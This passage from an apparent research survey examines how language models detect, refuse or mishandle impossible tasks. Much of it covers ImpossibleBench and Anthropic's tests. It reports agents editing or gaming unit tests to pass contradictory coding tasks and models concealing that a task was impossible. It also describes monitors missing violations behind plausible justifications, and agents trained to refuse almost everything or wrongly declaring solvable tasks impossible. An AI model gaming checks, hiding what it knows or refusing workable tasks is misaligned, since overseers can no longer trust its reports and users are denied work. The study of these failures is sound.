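The models' parameters didn't change, so they must already have had much of what they needed to abstain. Solving barely suffered, although this doesn't rule out false alarms on answerable problems that the models would have failed anyway. Reading the activations also worked better than repeatedly asking the model for its current answer and intervening when it said "I don't know", which brought R1 Distill Qwen 7B only to 42%. The method does need labelled examples to train the probe. When Du and Hu tried to find their direction without labels, the best AUC was 0.675. (A later section discusses probes designed to work without them.)

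### Rewarding a model for saying so

A more permanent remedy is to train the model itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can make the problem worse. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao report that all four models tested refused unanswerable questions much less often after such training. This is stronger evidence that rewards encourage guessing than the drop of one or two points in Tülu 3. They propose mixing unanswerable problems into the training and giving the full reward for refusing them.

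Rewarding a model for every refusal, whether or not the question has an answer, can teach it to refuse almost everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. An untrained agent that finds the answer less than 5% of the time gets more reward by refusing, so it may learn to refuse before it learns to search.

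UnsolvableRL, the training method from Peng and colleagues, tries to avoid both failures by rewarding the two kinds of refusal differently:

- A correct answer to a solvable problem earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0.
- "Unsolvable" earns 1 point if the problem really is unsolvable and loses 0.5 if it isn't. An invented solution to an unsolvable problem earns 0.
- "Beyond my capabilities" earns λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the model's own attempts at that problem that were correct, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ sets the size of the reward. With a target of 0.5, the model gains by admitting defeat on a problem it solves a quarter of the time and loses by doing so on one it solves three quarters of the time.

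The penalty of 0.5 does important work. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability *q*, and would solve it with probability *p* if it had a solution. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average, and "unsolvable" earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*). The second is larger when

$$q > \frac{p + 0.5}{p + 1.5}.$$

A model certain to solve the problem if it is solvable should answer "unsolvable" only when it puts the chance of that above 60%. For a model with no chance of solving it, the threshold is one third. Without the penalty for wrongly answering "unsolvable", this threshold would be zero, so a weak model would gain by calling every hard problem unsolvable. The Refusal set in SOOHAK has the same loophole.

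Peng and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable. The percentages below are for separate test problems.

| Model and test | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, all tests | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, contest mathematics | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 |
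| Qwen3 1.7B, all tests | 23.0 → 25.5 | 41.7 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, easy mazes | 0.0 → 0.0 | 85.6 → 95.2 |

The headline detection rate of more than 85% is for the larger model and comes mostly from puzzles. On easy mazes, this model now distinguishes solvable from unsolvable ones very well, since it wrongly rejected at most 3.5% of the solvable ones. The smaller model flags 95.2% of the blocked mazes but solves none of the solvable ones, so it may be calling nearly every maze unsolvable.

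Some models almost stopped detecting unsolvable problems when the unsolvable examples were removed from training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with the penalty on solvable problems alone cut the detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%. Every "unsolvable" verdict in such training is a mistake, so the model learns not to give one. Even without the penalty, training Llama 3 8B on solvable problems lowered its detection rate from 34.6% to 4.1%, while raising its share of correct solutions from 15.9% to 39.6%.

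In Peng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 4B's detection rate for unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 62.6% after training on solvable problems alone, without the penalty, possibly because learning to search a maze properly also helps a model establish that there is no way out. These results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them. Adding unsolvable examples raised the rate further, to 84.8%. Adding the penalty then lowered it to 81.5% but increased the share of solvable problems solved from 60.6% to 62.6%.

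A refusal is easier to check if it comes with a reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small Qwen model to refuse first and then name the missing information or ask for it. This would help an overseer tell whether the model has identified what is missing or is refusing automatically.

### Limited by ability or by training

Whether ability or training limits a model's rejection of impossible tasks depends on the flaw. For division by zero and similar errors, the activations of even small raw models contain a nearly perfect signal of the flaw, so a model that still answers mainly hasn't learned to report it. Liu and colleagues' monitor supports the same conclusion for many problems with missing conditions, since a well-timed warning was enough to change the reply.

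Contest mathematics looks different. Training raised Qwen3 4B's detection rate from 14.8% to 40.4% while its solving score hardly changed, which suggests that part of the problem was a reluctance to say "unsolvable". The model still missed about 60% of the contradictions. Its training set had only 32 unsolvable contest problems, so more examples might help, or the model might be unable to detect the remaining flaws. Mistral 7B's results on matrices are a clearer case of limited ability. The AUC of 0.554 means there is almost no signal at the end of the prompt for training to connect to the reply, so the model would first have to do the calculation, either internally or in written working.

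## Coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions (ImpossibleBench)

When a model misses a contradiction in a word problem, it gives a wrong answer, which anyone can find by checking the arithmetic. Coding tasks usually come with automatic checks called unit tests, short programs that run new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Programmers tend to treat a task as finished once all the tests pass. An agent given an impossible coding task can therefore try to make the tests pass without doing what the user asked, an option that a chatbot lacks.

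Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents do this. They took working coding tasks, altered a test in each to conflict with the written specification, and counted every pass as a violation.

### Making a coding task impossible

Suppose a specification asks for a function that computes Olivia's contest score, with 5 points for each correct answer and 2 off for each wrong one. One of the tests runs the function on seven correct answers and three wrong ones and expects 29. Zhong and colleagues alter tests like this in two ways:

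- In the *one-off* version, they change the expected value, so the test expects 30.
- In the *conflicting* version, they keep the original test and add a copy with a different value, so the function would have to return both 29 and 30 for the same input.

A correct function fails the tests in both versions. A solver has to compare the test with the specification to find the flaw in the one-off version. In the conflicting version, the tests contradict each other, so a solver can find the flaw from the tests alone.

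The tasks come from two established benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard contest-style problems, each solved with a single function. SWE-bench Verified supplied 349 bug reports from real open-source projects, where a fix can involve several files. Each task exists in both versions.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the bug reports, the team ran the altered tests on the original developers' fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed (8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones). The team skipped this check for the contest problems because it had no reference solutions for them, so a few may still be solvable.

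In the main experiments, agents could make up to ten submissions and learned after each one which tests had failed. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told agents to stop if they found one inconsistent with the function's documented behaviour. An agent could not both follow the specification and pass the tests, but it could still write the correct function, say which test was wrong and leave it failing.

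The pass rate measures action, the last of the four abilities this report distinguishes. A low rate doesn't show that a model rejected the tasks, because an agent that reports the conflict is scored the same as one that tries to force a pass and fails. The unaltered tasks would make good solvable twins, but *d′* can't be calculated without the share of each kind that a model flagged. The study also didn't test human programmers, so the judgement gap can't be calculated either.

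### Do stronger models violate more often?

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug reports, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting bug reports, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. All eight models averaged 38% on the conflicting reports, so the other five averaged about 30%.

The rates on contest problems were much lower. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions (three out of 103). The contest problems are shorter, but they were also set up differently. Models saw the function and its tests together in the prompt and had no tools, so they couldn't edit the tests. The instructions for these problems also told them to "critically evaluate the unit tests", whereas the instructions for the bug reports only told them what to do if they happened to find a flaw. The gap between 76% and 2.9% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of task complexity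 alone.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally have higher violation rates. The best support comes from OpenAI's models on the bug reports. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, had a high violation rate, while the older GPT-4.1 passed so few of the conflicting tasks that the team had only 13 passes to classify from two set-ups of 349 tasks each.

Several other comparisons point the other way:

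- Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 are newer and more capable than Sonnet 3.7, but their rates on the one-off bug reports were 16 and 22 points lower.
- On the conflicting contest problems, with the strictest instructions, GPT-5 passed 1% and the older o3 33%.
- GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 were within five points of each other on the conflicting bug reports, a spread that chance could produce with 349 tasks.

Among newer models, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, likewise found rates that differ widely and don't rise steadily with strength.

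Where stronger models violate the specification more often, skill may be part of the reason. Zhong and colleagues found that agents violated the specification more often on tasks that were easier in their original form. Passing the tests for a bug report still requires understanding the code, so a weak agent can try to force a pass, fail, and not be counted. If two models were equally inclined to violate the specification, the one better at programming would have the higher rate. The published rates count only successful attempts, and counting failed ones too would separate inclination from skill.

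### Clearer instructions, feedback and a way to stop

ImpossibleBench tried four wordings of the instructions on the contest problems whose tests contradicted the specification. The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests. The second left out the instruction to pass the tests. The third asked the model to look for flawed tests and said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop, explain what was wrong with the flawed test and not adapt the code to pass it. All four forbade changing the tests.

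GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting tasks with either of the first two wordings. The table compares pass rates on these tasks under loose and strict wordings, and then shows the effect of adding an option to stop.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose → strict wording | Contest problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | — |
| Loose → strict wording | Bug reports | 66% → 54% | — | 55% → 50% |
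| No option → option to stop and flag | Bug reports | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller fall |

The wording did not significantly change how many of the *unaltered* contest problems the models solved. The strict version therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of every test, as a warning did with GPT-3.5 on flawed word problems. GPT-5 could evidently tell that something was wrong with these tasks, and what it did about it depended on the wording. It is also debatable whether every pass under the loosest wording is a violation, because that wording asked for two incompatible things and passing the tests was one of them.

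The wording mattered much less on the bug reports. Opus 4.1's pass rate fell by five points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5's fell by 12 points, which probably isn't, but the model still passed more than half of the tasks despite being told to stop.

One reason may be that it had no good way to stop. In the main experiments, agents had to use a fixed number of turns, and an agent that submitted a correct fix learned only that a test had failed. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the share of ordinary bug reports solved from 80% to 83%, and the share of conflicting ones passed from 33% to 38%. A failed test usually means that the code needs more work, but on an impossible task even correct code fails, so each round of feedback gives the agent another reason to try something else.

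Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for a human. For GPT-5, this had a much larger effect on the bug-report tasks than the stricter wording did. The phrase gave the model a way to object. Performance on unaltered tasks fell relatively little, so the models can't have been using the phrase to avoid many of them.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. When agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer ordinary ones and had no way to notice that a test was wrong. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored performance on ordinary tasks and prevented some of the violations. Read-only access was particularly effective with Opus 4.1, which mostly passed impossible tasks by editing the tests.

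### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic ran a similar test before *ImpossibleBench* appeared. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the document describing Anthropic's tests of the new models) covers an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic (2025) published the card in May and corrected this evaluation's numbers in September. Zhong and colleagues note that the card for Opus 4.1 didn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored its impossible tasks.

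In April 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos Preview on its impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction that discouraged shortcuts. In both conditions, Mythos Preview had a lower violation rate than all of Anthropic's previous models. The card presents the rates in a chart, and *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on the card, gives these values:

| | No extra instruction | Instruction against shortcuts |
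|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Anthropic calls the reduction slight in its caption. All four values are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had 40 tasks. If it did, the two models differ by three tasks without the instruction and seven with it, and either difference could be due to chance. The results are still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stronger models commit more violations, since Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors. The rates can't be compared with those in *ImpossibleBench* because the tasks are different.

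The same card describes impossible tasks on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should go back to the user rather than write a new email and forward that. Mythos Preview invented what was missing less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions discouraged this, its rate was 3.8%, against 31.6% for Opus 4.6 (*Section 4a*). It still did so sometimes, as when Anthropic asked it to label a nonexistent entry in a project's list of issues and it created the entry first.

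The coding result is hard to follow any further because the tables of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 don't list an impossible coding test by name. Anthropic may report such a test under a broader heading.

### Three readings of a pass

Zhong and colleagues call every pass cheating, which suggests the model knew what it was doing. But a pass has at least three possible explanations. The model may have missed the conflict, noticed it and taken the test as the real instruction, or noticed it and concealed it. A reminder to check the tests would help in the first case and clearer priorities in the second, while the third would call for closer supervision.

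A model could plausibly pass without noticing the contradiction only in the one-off version. It could read the tests, write code that meets them and never compare the code with the specification, much as people accept Moses in the question about the Ark. This is very unlikely in the conflicting version. If the tests are unchanged, the code has to meet two incompatible demands about the same input, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If the model edited a test, it must have found something there to change. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting bug reports, and in most of those cases it had probably registered that ordinary code couldn't pass all the tests. Its higher rate of 76% in the one-off version may include some oversights, but the 22-point difference doesn't measure them, because conflicting tests are also harder to pass.

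The results with the option to stop support the same conclusion. GPT-5 could only flag a conflict it had found, and its pass rate fell by 45 points when the option was available. Some of that drop may come from the extra instruction to report errors in the task, which may have prompted the model to look for them. Opus 4.1 used the option less effectively, but more than 79% of its passes on the conflicting bug reports relied mainly on changing the tests, so it seems to have noticed the problem and resolved it without asking.

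Treating the test as the real instruction can be reasonable. Programmers often write tests to specify details that a description leaves open, and a bug report rarely gives every value. The team's quality check showed that an altered test was incompatible with the original developers' fix, but not that it contradicted every sensible reading of the bug report.

One transcript shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has misunderstood a task or made up a justification. The task, taken from a bug report, was to make a database tool use the current names of two settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test passed only if the outdated setting took priority when a user supplied both. Opus 4.1 explained that the test reflected what the code supported at the time, decided that it should "maintain backward compatibility", and wrote code that gave priority to the outdated setting.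 Keeping old settings working is normal practice, and a programmer might have made the same argument in good faith. But preferring the old setting defeats the purpose of the fix, and according to the test's name, the new one should have priority. Zhong and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

Concealment is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires evidence both that the model knew and that it hid what it knew. Some passes were not concealed. In one, Sonnet 3.7 changed a test it had been told to leave alone, and added a comment explaining why the original expectation couldn't hold. It had noticed the conflict and openly overruled the test, which doesn't fit any of the three accounts. In another, GPT-5 left a comment describing its workaround as something the tests expected. Anyone reading the code could find that comment, but it didn't disclose that the tests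 contradicted each other.

The team also had models read the transcripts and decide whether the agent had cheated. The instructions said that the tests might be faulty and that the reader should answer "cheating" when in doubt. On the contest problems, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations. On the bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 57% to 65%. The backward-compatibility argument was one of those that got past Opus 4. A large share of the violations therefore looked like honest work to a reader that was actively searching for them, which would happen if the agent believed its own justification and also if it didn't. (A later section deals with deliberately impossible tasks as a test of honesty.)

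A model's reasoning sometimes shows whether it noticed that a task was impossible. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes an example from Anthropic's card for Opus 4 in which the model was asked to prove a theorem. It worked out in its private reasoning that the theorem couldn't be true, then produced a superficially reasonable proof. The model clearly noticed the problem and concealed it, though the task was in mathematics, not code.

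When the reasoning contains no such admission, researchers can look at the model's activations. Anthropic examined cases in which Mythos Preview had behaved deceptively or exceeded its instructions, and regularly found internal signs of rule violation and concealment as the model acted, even when its written reasoning gave no clear indication of them. The company reports similar awareness in Mythos 5. Neither finding is specifically about impossible coding tasks, and the cautions about reading knowledge from a probe apply here too. Still, the findings mean that a transcript that shows no awareness is poor evidence that the model was unaware. In reviewing Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic also found a milder form of the same behaviour, in which the model decided that a problem contained a typo and solved a corrected version without telling anyone.

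The violations may also be part of a broader tendency to bluff. The forum post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, reports that models that cheat more often on agent tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this correlation as weak evidence of a general tendency, since the priorities of each model's developer could also produce it. It doesn't determine how much of the behaviour comes from deceptive intent and how much from a rule of thumb that happens to mislead.

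## Agents that lack a needed tool, and agents that give up wrongly

While a coding agent facing contradictory tests has all the tools it needs, an agent can also get a consistent request that requires a tool it lacks, such as paying a bill when no payment service is connected. That agent should stop and name the missing tool. But agents also stop when they have the right tools and use them badly, and a person who reads "this can't be done" may not be able to tell which happened.

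### Taking away the tools that every successful run used

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned solvable tasks into impossible ones in three stages:

1. They collected 2,327 tasks from four public test sets, each with a fixed list of tools. The tasks range from single function calls to long exchanges with airline and shop customers.
2. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks. The team noted which tools each successful run had used, and kept those that all the successful runs had in common.
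3. They removed the common tools from the list.

If one run booked a flight by searching, holding a seat and paying, and another only searched and paid, the team would remove the search and payment tools, which both runs used. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks, which the team gave to nine models. The prompt told the models to first check whether they had the tools they needed and, if not, to reply "STOP" and say what was missing. It also forbade workarounds and answers from memory. The test therefore measures whether models recognise that a tool is missing when they are told to check.

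The table gives percentages. The first two score columns are averages over the four test sets, and the last two cover only the largest set, which consists of function calls.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Impossible tasks rejected | Function calls: rejected | Function calls: false alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 45.4 | 71.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.2 | 51.1 | 73.0 | 14.0 |
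| Qwen3.5 397B | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 58.4 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 58.0 | 42.2 | 61.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 57.9 | 26.1 | 50.3 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 44.6 | 70.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 20.2 |

Cheng and colleagues don't report false alarms, but the completion rates set an upper limit on them, because a model that stops at a solvable task hasn't completed it. This assumes that the original tasks were run with the same prompt as the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the original function-call tasks, so it wrongly stopped at 16.7% of them at most, and its *d′* there is at least 1.7. These limits are too loose to rank the models. They are nearly useless for the customer-service tasks, because no model completed more than about a quarter of the originals. GPT-OSS-120B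 had the highest rejection rate on those tasks (74.8%) and the lowest completion rate (12.1%), which is consistent with frequent false alarms.

Stronger agents were not clearly better at rejecting impossible tasks. The two OpenAI models completed the fewest original tasks but rejected impossible ones most often. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between completion and rejection rates is about −0.2, but most of the completion rates are so close together that their order means little.

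Size had opposite effects in two model families. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model rejected about twice as many impossible tasks as the smallest. The rise wasn't steady, although the paper describes it that way, because the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 35-billion and 122-billion ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion model wrongly carried on 29.3% more often than the 70-billion one. Part of that decline may come from the scoring. The larger Llama often called no tools but offered partial answers or conditional suggestions without saying that it had to stop, and the test counted such replies as carrying on.

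Reasoning helped two of the three Qwen models tested both with and without it. It raised the rejection rate by 14.6 percentage points in both the 35-billion and the 122-billion model, but lowered it by 4.7 points in the largest, which tended to suggest outside services the user could try. These results come from switching reasoning on and off in the same model, so they don't contradict the losses that *AbstentionBench* found after models were trained to reason.

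The largest improvement came from splitting the work between a model that plans and a model that carries out the plan. Working alone, Qwen3.5 122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the pair carried on with only 2.6%. Having to list the capabilities a task needs before calling any tool may reveal early that one is missing. But the team ran these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that nearly always replied "STOP" would score just as well.

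### Whether a missing tool makes a task impossible

When Peng and colleagues blocked a maze, they used a computer search to confirm that no route remained. Removing a tool doesn't guarantee that a task is impossible, because even if three models all used that tool, it may be the only way to do the task or just the obvious one.

Cheng and colleagues therefore had two people with experience of building agents check 283 of the tasks for substitutes among the remaining tools. The two reviewers confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, the team had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopaedia and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. If the same share of the whole set is solvable, about 55 tasks are wrongly labelled impossible. A model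 could then be right to carry on with around 5% of the tasks, but even GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5%.

Some of the original tasks may also have been unsolvable before any tools were removed. The paper states that the team kept only tasks that all three models had completed, and 107 of the 165 customer-service tasks passed this filter. Yet in the main test, GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of those 165 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 16.4%, so the filter must have used a looser standard of success or very different runs. The annotators checked whether the removed tools were necessary, but not whether anyone could do the task with them.

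Carrying on also doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the missing tool. The team read 100 cases in which agents had apparently completed an impossible task, and in 91 of them the agent had answered without calling any tool, perhaps because the models had seen these public test sets in training. The paper treats the answers as correct, but its counts of completed tasks equal its counts of *continued* tasks for every model on every test set, so possibly nobody checked them. An agent that answers from memory breaks the rules of the test, but it may have known that the tool was missing, and a real user might be happy with its answer if it was right.

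### Robots that called solvable tasks impossible

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, examined the opposite error. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, write programs for a simulated robot arm that opens drawers and moves dishes. The model tried each program from 15 practice positions, read the records, and revised the program. A second copy of the model coordinated the work and decided when to close a task, and a shared library stored lessons from each task for use in later ones. The final program was run from 50 new positions.

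The team read the closing reports of every attempt that ended below 80% success and counted those that blamed a supposedly impossible step. Under an existing procedure called ASPIRE, the model made such claims on an average of 21 tasks per pass through 60. For 19.5 of those 21, some other run reached at least 80%, so the model wrongly declared about a third of the 60 tasks impossible. The test contained no tasks known to be impossible, so *d′* can't be calculated.

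The paper lists 11 of the false claims, all on tasks where another run succeeded at least 90% of the time. Several start from a correct measurement. In one, the model found that a bowl's rim was 10.2 cm wide, too wide for the gripper's jaws to span, and concluded that the robot couldn't pick it up. But a gripper can pinch a rim without spanning the whole dish, as a later program did with a wide plate in 98% of its test runs. In another, a drawer moved 1.9 cm and the model inferred that a mechanical stop was blocking it, but the gripper had missed the handle.

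Other claims had even less to do with the task. When asked to put a plate on the stove, the model measured a bowl because the task's internal name mentioned one, then reported that the bowl was too wide to grip. The coordinator also ended work on a second drawer task by citing the conclusion about the first, without any evidence of failure from the second task.

A check by another copy of the model didn't reliably catch these errors. In one case, a program failed from all 15 practice positions, and the model proposed the lesson that a narrow, top-heavy bottle couldn't go into the basket. A verifier followed the same description, failed too, and judged the lesson sound, although repeating a failed method can't show that every other method would fail. The lesson was added to the library and cited in the next task, which failed from all 50 test positions. Other runs placed the same bottle every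 time.

Deleting the false claims helped little. The team took seven tasks on which the model had never succeeded, removed or rewrote every claim of impossibility in its library, and required the model to try three different strategies before declaring a task blocked. It then succeeded in 9 of 350 test runs, all on one task. The strategies it tried tended to be small variations on its original one, and it kept the same explanation for the failures. With a library that Claude Opus 5.5 had written for these tasks, the same model succeeded in 342 of 350 runs. That library included code, so the result is an upper bound on what better advice could do. The 27-billion-parameter model could evidently carry out the right strategies but couldn't come up with them.

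Better information about each failure helped more. Skeptic, the team's method, gives the model a log of physical effects, such as whether the hand reached its target and whether the jaws closed on anything. It also adds a lesson to the library only if the program behind it worked from at least 8 of the 15 practice positions. This rule alone reduced the number of tasks with false claims only from 19.5 to 16. The full method reduced it to 8.5 and raised average success on the 60 tasks from 70.1% to 86.9%.

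A log that omits relevant information can lead the model to give up wrongly. In one run, the robot had to turn off a stove, and its program succeeded from 12 of the 15 practice positions. The log didn't record the knob's angle, so after the three failures the model concluded that the knob couldn't turn, and the coordinator closed a task that the program could usually do. These results come from one model in simulation. Five other open models of similar or larger size couldn't complete the original procedure.

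### Predicting one's own success

An agent that could predict its own failures would have less reason to conclude that a task was impossible. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models, which improved as their general ability rose. Most Claude models still did worse than several models from OpenAI and Meta.

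A second experiment offered each model nine contracts in turn. The model earned a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many at first, learned from its losses, and by the fifth contract was accepting about half. Its profits rose, but it didn't get any better at predicting which tasks it could do. It had moved its threshold, in the terms used for Judge A and Judge B. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

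Barkan and colleagues also asked models to re-estimate their chances of success after every step of longer software repairs. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned at length predicted their success no better than the others. No people took part, so the study could not measure a judgement gap, but the paper cites a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their chances on trivia and drawings about as well as people did, or better.

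In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on harder repairs. After each run, another copy of the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. The AUCs measure how well these estimates separated successes from failures.

| Model | Average estimate after the run | Actual success | AUC before the run | AUC after the run |
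|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Even the best of these AUCs implies a *d′* of only about 0.5. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the finished code, perhaps because plausible code raised their confidence, but with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Estimates made during a run were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as far on runs that went on to succeed. A rule that stopped the agent when it lost confidence would therefore have stopped some of those successful runs too.

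The activations may hold better information than these stated estimates, as they did for impossible problems. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of four open reasoning models at the end of a mathematics question, before the model began reasoning. The classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question. The questions came from several contests, so the classifiers may partly have learned which questions are hard, as the paper acknowledges. Predictions based on difficulty would still help save effort, but they wouldn't require the model to represent anything about itself.

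### Admitting defeat at Countdown

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, used puzzles with three to eight numbers, where more numbers make a puzzle harder. They call a puzzle "unsolvable" if a model solves it in at most half its attempts, so the study is about the limits of a model's ability, not impossible tasks.

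Five models, from Qwen3 8B to the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never gave up unprompted, even on Countdown puzzles they usually failed. This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that models overreach regardless of size. When invited to admit defeat, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 began to refuse some puzzles, but GPT-OSS-120B still refused none. Yet GPT-OSS-120B was one of the two best models at stopping when a tool was missing. A model can find out that a tool is missing by reading the tool list, while a Countdown puzzle contains no sign that the model will fail to solve it.

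The study found that Qwen3 32B, with the invitation, wrongly attempted puzzles beyond its ability in 20% of cases and refused ones it could do in 3.4%. From the easiest puzzles to the hardest, the share of "unsolvable" ones it refused fell from 100% to 30%, while the share of solvable ones it refused rose from 0% to 10%. A change in its threshold for refusing would not alone explain both trends, so its judgement got worse as the puzzles got harder.

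Guan and colleagues then trained smaller models to give up on puzzles they were unlikely to solve. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model scored better on average by refusing whenever its chance of being right was below one half. Because models rarely refuse without training, the team also rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training data. Before training, 65.5% of the puzzles that Qwen3 8B didn't solve ended in a wrong or endless attempt rather than a refusal. Their method cut this share to 7.0% without lowering accuracy, while ordinary training for correct answers raised it to 99.0%. On Sudoku, which wasn't part of the training, their method cut the share from 89.4% to 43.0%.

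The paper's own example of a good refusal shows what this reward leaves out. The puzzle asks for 151 from the numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The trained model apologises that it can't solve the puzzle and reports that it found no valid expression, but one exists:

$$(65 + 90) + \frac{44 - 8 \times (52 + 37)}{99 + 68} = 155 - 4 = 151$$

The refusal accurately describes the model's limits, but a user could easily read it as a statement about the puzzle itself. The separate replies that Peng and colleagues trained would avoid this confusion.

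### How better agents move the boundary

Two of the robot tasks, pushing a plate to the front of the stove and opening a bottom drawer, looked as though they might be impossible. Qwen3.8-27B declared them impossible in every run that attempted them, and the audit could not refute this. But with Opus 5.5's library, the same model using the same simulated arm completed them in 90% and 100% of test runs, so it had lacked only a good strategy.

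Stronger models find such strategies themselves. Sun and colleagues cite figures from the ASPIRE paper showing that, on the full set of 80 robot tasks under ASPIRE, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 58.3% success, Claude Opus 5 92.8%, GPT-6 Astra 95.3% and Opus 5.5 98.6%. Opus 5.5 therefore succeeded at most of what Opus 4.6 failed to do.

Cheng and colleagues limit their method to fixed lists of tools because an agent that can find new tools may get around a missing one. So if a newer model carries on with more of these tasks, it could have worse judgement, or it could have found a route that the people who labelled the tasks impossible didn't consider. A task that contains a contradiction, however, stays impossible for every model. For example, no whole number of correct answers gives Olivia 30 points when she answers all ten problems.

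Training a model to refuse at its present limit has the same problem, since the right place to stop changes once the model can do more. Verdicts stored for later agents need particular care. The library entry about the top-heavy bottle recorded one program's failure as a fact about the bottle, and the agent that read it failed at a task that others completed every time. An entry that named the model, the tools and the method that had failed would have left the next agent a reason to try something else. (A later section covers how an overseer can check a claim of impossibility.)

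## Broken test problems that experts wrote and approved

Specialists wrote and approved many AI benchmark problems that turned out to have no correct answer as posed, so benchmarks provide evidence about experts as well as models. SOOHAK's reviewers caught its faulty research problems before publication. Later audits found faulty problems in the published versions of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

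### Wrong answer keys, wrong statements and wrong tests

Many broken questions can be answered perfectly well, and only the official answer is wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 questions written by subject-matter experts. One of them concerns speculative decoding, a way of making a language model write faster. A "draft" model proposes each token *t*, and a "target" model accepts it with probability

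$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

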